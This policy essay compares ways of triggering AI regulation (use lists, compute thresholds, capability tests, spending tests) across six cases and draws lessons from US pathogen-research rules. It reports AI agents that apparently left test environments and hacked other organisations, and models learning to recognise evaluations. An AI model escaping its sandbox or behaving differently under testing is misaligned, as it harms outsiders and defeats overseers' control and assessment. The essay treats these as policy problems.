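California's law sensibly requires its advisers to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute and revenue do fairly well on all three criteria. Measured capability does badly on the first, because it can't be measured until the model exists. It often does badly on the third as well.

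Companies can change their own triggers fastest. Under SB 53, a large developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but no authority has to approve the change. A company can therefore raise a biology threshold it finds inconvenient, as long as it explains why. This flexibility helps when a test turns out to be badly designed, but there is a risk that a company will loosen a threshold to keep up with a competitor that has just released a stronger model.

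The effect of all these triggers can change while their wording stays the same. A revenue test covers more companies as the industry grows. A capability test stops being useful once every new model passes it, or once models learn to recognise when someone is testing them, which Pachocki expects to happen more often. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are already getting harder to measure.

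A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time in two ways. As ordinary models grow, more of them cross 10²⁵ FLOP despite being far from the most capable, and better methods let small developers build models with dangerous abilities using less compute than that. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, it would exempt the ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones, and if it lowered the threshold, it would catch the efficient ones along with many harmless models. Any single threshold will make some errors, so the Commission would have to correct them by using its power to designate individual models, which would require good tests.

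## Domain lists and capability triggers tested on the same cases

Lists of uses also fail, but mostly on different cases from compute thresholds. A compute threshold would miss a small program that scores benefit claimants for fraud, even though such a program can ruin people. A list of uses can miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the model may be dangerous before anyone has put it to a particular use.

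The table shows how six cases would be treated under a list like Annex III, under the EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and under a capability test. The capability test, in the last column, is a hypothetical law that makes developers test for a named danger before release and places extra duties on any developer whose model shows it. Where a trigger applies, the cell also gives the timing and who bears the main duty.

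| Case | List like Annex III | Compute threshold | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that scores benefit claimants for fraud | Yes, before sale: the provider, with lighter duties for the benefits office | No | No, because it can do nothing unusual |
| CV screener | Yes, before sale: the provider, with lighter duties for the employer | Only for a large model underneath it, during training: that model's developer | No, because almost any language model can rank CVs |
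| Image model that can undress people | No, though a separate ban applies | Usually not | Yes, before release: the developer |
| Companion chatbot | Mostly not | Only for a large model underneath it, during training: that model's developer | Doubtful, because the danger depends on the design and the user |
| Frontier model that could help with biological weapons | No | Yes, during training: the developer | Yes, after training: the developer |
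| AI agents that left their test environments | No | Probably, during training: the developer, unless a research exemption applies | Perhaps, if the developer tests them before connecting them to tools |

A harmful system may need very little computation. A fraud model with 10,000 parameters needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations to train on one pass through a million past cases, which is less than one 100-trillionth of the EU threshold. It is dangerous because the benefits office can use its output to stop someone's payments.

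If a CV screener runs on a large model, the compute threshold applies to that model, but the duties it triggers concern systemic risk. The model's developer could meet all those duties even if the screener unfairly rejected older applicants.

Capability tests suit image generators better, because a tester can ask for a nude picture of a consenting volunteer and look at the result. But most powerful generators could produce one if they had no filters, so the test has to cover the finished product with its filters on.

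The companion chatbot is the hardest case for all three triggers. Suppose two companies build companions on the same model, and one companion refers a suicidal user to a helpline while the other urges him to keep talking. The model's abilities and training compute are the same in both cases, so only a rule about the product can separate the two companions.

A list of uses is little help against biological weapons, because it relies on deployers to carry out their duties, and a person planning an attack won't. The compute threshold applies earlier than a capability test. The test is more precise, but it depends on the developer running it honestly.

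Annex III clearly covers two of the six cases, and the compute threshold clearly covers one and probably covers another. The cases are deliberately varied and are not a sample of real AI systems, so the results show that the triggers fail on different cases, but not which trigger fails more often in practice.

### The agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No version of Annex III would have covered these agents, because it classifies systems by intended purpose, and nobody had sold the agents for a listed use or intended them to attack outsiders. The malware ban that one member state suggested to the European Commission would not have covered them either, because it concerned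 systems "intended to develop or distribute malware".

The EU is using its rules for powerful models instead. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Requests to providers of the most advanced models cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of.

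The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had reached any organisations based in the EU. On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers such escapes. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The lawyers' argument is stronger for an unreleased model than for a new test of one that customers already use. If the lawyers are right about both incidents,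 the compute threshold identifies the right companies but imposes no duty on them when the danger arises.

### The case for regulating uses

The programmer Willison (2024) quotes Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching group fast.ai. Howard argues that if creators of general-purpose tools are liable for what others do with them, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make such tools. He would regulate applications in high-risk areas, such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, but not model development.

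This fits the fraud program and the CV screener well, because the people who sell and use them can see who gets hurt, but it doesn't fit the escaped agents, which caused harm before they had any users. Howard's claim about big businesses is a prediction, and laws passed since then haven't really tested it. California and New York, for example, exempt smaller companies from their heavier duties.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) doesn't take sides, but it gives another reason to regulate close to the harm: rules become less targeted further up the supply chain. A developer that makes its model refuse questions about viruses may hinder a would-be attacker, but it also hinders a vaccine researcher. A rule for hiring software doesn't affect either of them.

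They also advise lawmakers to identify the actor best placed to prevent each harm. That advice explains the table better than a general preference for regulating uses does. The seller of a CV screener can test it for bias against older applicants, but only the developer of an unreleased agent can secure the environment where the agent is tested.

A Fortune article (2026) criticizes capability tests, arguing that regulators can't anticipate every task a model may receive, tool it may use or setting it may work in, so they should require continuous evaluation in the real world. The companion chatbot supports this, since problems may appear only after a lonely user has talked with it for weeks. For biological weapons, however, evidence from real use could come too late to prevent an attack.

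US states already lean towards regulating uses and harms. They enacted almost 150 AI laws in 2025, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. A survey by the International Center for Law & Economics found that most state legislative activity does not regulate how AI systems are built.

### The case for regulating models

According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, a compute threshold is attractive because compute tracks capability, is fairly easy to verify, and is expensive. Training one of the largest models can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

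Caputo (2025) adds that governments can roughly predict what a training run will produce and prepare for it, and that the burden falls on large companies instead of users. But he warns that these advantages depend on progress coming from ever larger initial training runs, and he sees growing evidence that this era is ending.

A training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that o1-mini could beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly took less compute than that to train.

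They also show that counting compute involves awkward choices. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy, and lawmakers have to decide whether the extra computation counts. If two states decide differently, the same model could exceed the threshold in only one of them.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would replace fixed figures with a definition based on capabilities. It wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop the definition with the private sector and keep it up to date. This would help with the biology case if good tests existed. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that when a dangerous test result triggers the law, developers have a reason not to look for such results. A law could reduce that problem by requiring every large developer to run the tests, but it would then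 need another trigger to decide which developers are large.

None of this helps the benefit claimant or the job applicant. A rule on models could apply to every leading language model and still not cover the fraud program.

### The case for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies that spend heavily on advanced AI. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on the relevant research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current year. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, likewise wants policy to focus on the companies that build AI and on who controls data, compute and models.

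The two authors compare AI developers with banks. Unlike a medicine, which rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, a safe financial product can become dangerous overnight because of a failure inside the bank. Similarly, a developer's security, staff vetting and internal use of models can create risks that can't be identified by examining any single model. Their proposal could require regular reports on newly discovered capabilities, which would avoid disputes over whether an update counts as a new model.

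The case of the escaped agents strongly supports this view, because the danger arose inside the companies before any sale. A spending trigger would also cover a startup with ample funding but little revenue. Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but other areas of law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. With so few firms at the frontier, such splitting would be easy to spot.

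The proposal is weaker against a small company that copies a dangerous skill into a cheap model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach could be under-inclusive if such models spread, and that they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which is sensible but doesn't stop anyone from making a virus.

They limit the proposal to the most advanced systems and don't consider how to regulate narrow programs such as those that process insurance claims, so the fraud program isn't a counterexample to their argument. They do criticize broad laws on uses, such as the Texas bill HB 1709. They argue that, under the bill's definition of a decision, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment because the platform's algorithm chose who saw the advert.

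That is a good objection to the bill's wording, but better drafting could answer much of it. Annex III, for instance, covers targeted job advertising but places most of the work on the software's provider, so a café owner who posts a vacancy doesn't have to explain how the algorithm works.

A developer rule also needs someone to enforce it. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a proposal for an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Companies could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The body could draw on expertise that regulators lack, but critics fear that the industry would capture it.

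### What has evidence behind it

Measurements support the link between compute and capability, but o1-mini is evidence that the link has weakened. The agent incidents show that harm to outsiders can begin during testing. As for how systems are used, faulty welfare programs in the Netherlands and Sweden show that software with modest capabilities can hurt many people.

Claims about how well each kind of law works rest mostly on argument rather than evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect laws on uses to discourage companies from adopting AI, but they reason from the text of HB 1709, which never became law. Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, and the EU's duties for Annex III systems haven't started. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, which is plausible but also untested. New York changed its spending test within months of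 adopting it, but for political reasons rather than in response to new technology.

### Three ways to combine the triggers

The EU already uses two layers. Nannini and colleagues explain that when a software firm builds a recruitment agent on another company's model, the law applies separately to the model and the agent. The model's developer handles risks shared by every product built on it, the software firm handles bias in hiring, and the employer oversees the results. Together with the bans, these layers cover five of the six cases, provided the research exemption doesn't apply to the escaped agents. Most companion chatbots remain outside the stricter rules.

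The layers can also make it unclear which company is responsible for a failure. A model may behave well in its developer's tests but badly once a software firm connects it to email and a staff database, and each company may blame the other. Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, so companies had to work out much of the boundary between their responsibilities themselves.

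Lawmakers can also pair a listed harm with a duty to install safeguards, as the EU did for sexual deepfakes. The model's size and stated purpose then matter much less. For example, a law could prohibit supplying a companion chatbot that foreseeably and reproducibly encourages self-harm and lacks reasonable safeguards. Texas has banned AI intended to encourage self-harm, but that ban doesn't cover a company that is merely careless.

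This would help the lonely user more than the other combinations would, but it would be harder to apply than the deepfake ban. A court can recognise a fake nude from a single picture, but a chatbot may isolate someone over hundreds of messages that each look kind. Lawmakers also have to know about a harm before they can list it.

Adding a general clause to a list can cover harms that nobody has named. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices lists practices that are always unfair and bans others that meet a general test. The European Commission points out that the directive may apply to addictive design whether or not AI is involved. A companion app that makes users feel guilty whenever they try to leave might break the general ban without matching anything on the list.

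A general clause mostly works after somebody complains, because it doesn't specify which tests the app's maker should run before launch. It is a reasonable backstop for companion chatbots but a poor main defence against biological weapons.

### What happened when a list of pathogens gave way to outcomes

US policy on dangerous pathogen research is an earlier test of moving from a list to a general rule. A 2012 policy covered research on 15 named agents and toxins, but only when that research was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. Guidance issued in 2017 dealt separately with research that made potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous.

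A policy adopted in 2024 combined the two kinds of oversight and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. That September, Reason (2025) reported that the White House had missed its deadline. The replacement came out on 28 July 2026, almost 15 months after the order.

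Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new policy replaces frameworks built around a limited list of pathogens with one based on the possible consequences of research. A list of organisms is a poor guide to the danger of an experiment that changes them, since an unlisted virus can become more dangerous than a listed one. Officials had also long worried that an altered pathogen might escape from a laboratory, and the dispute over the origin of Covid-19 increased that worry.

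*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment or the return of an extinct pathogen. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". This second, general condition narrows the list of outcomes, whereas a general clause in consumer law extends the list it accompanies.

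If a project might meet both conditions, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. The body should normally answer within 90 days. Each year, it can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that the rule didn't apply. The AI Act has no fixed equivalent for providers who decide that their products fall outside Annex III.

The broader rule covers more cases, but scientists find it hard to predict which ones. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, thinks the rule could be too loose or too strict. It also reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, which may settle some of these cases.

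There is some evidence that vague wording causes trouble in practice. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) held a two-day workshop on the 2024 policy with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, described in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*. Participants supported the policy's aims but found key terms unclear, and one said that people in their position "literally don't know how to apply this". Because participants were invited and the policy was not yet in effect, the workshop can't show how often institutions would have made mistakes, but it does show that replacing Annex III with a general risk test would need worked examples from the start.

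The American experience with listing pathogens offers little guidance on whether to list hiring or credit scoring, because Annex III lists uses rather than dangerous things. It is more relevant to the choice between a compute threshold and a capability test. Even there the comparison is imperfect, because an AI developer may discover a model's abilities only after training it, whereas a biologist can usually describe what an experiment is meant to produce.

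The US policy is also enforced through grants. A researcher who fails to report dangerous work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, a penalty that would have little effect on a large AI company. The policy also doesn't normally prohibit purely computational research. The funding ban therefore covers a federally funded laboratory that plans to make a more contagious virus, but not the AI model that designs it.
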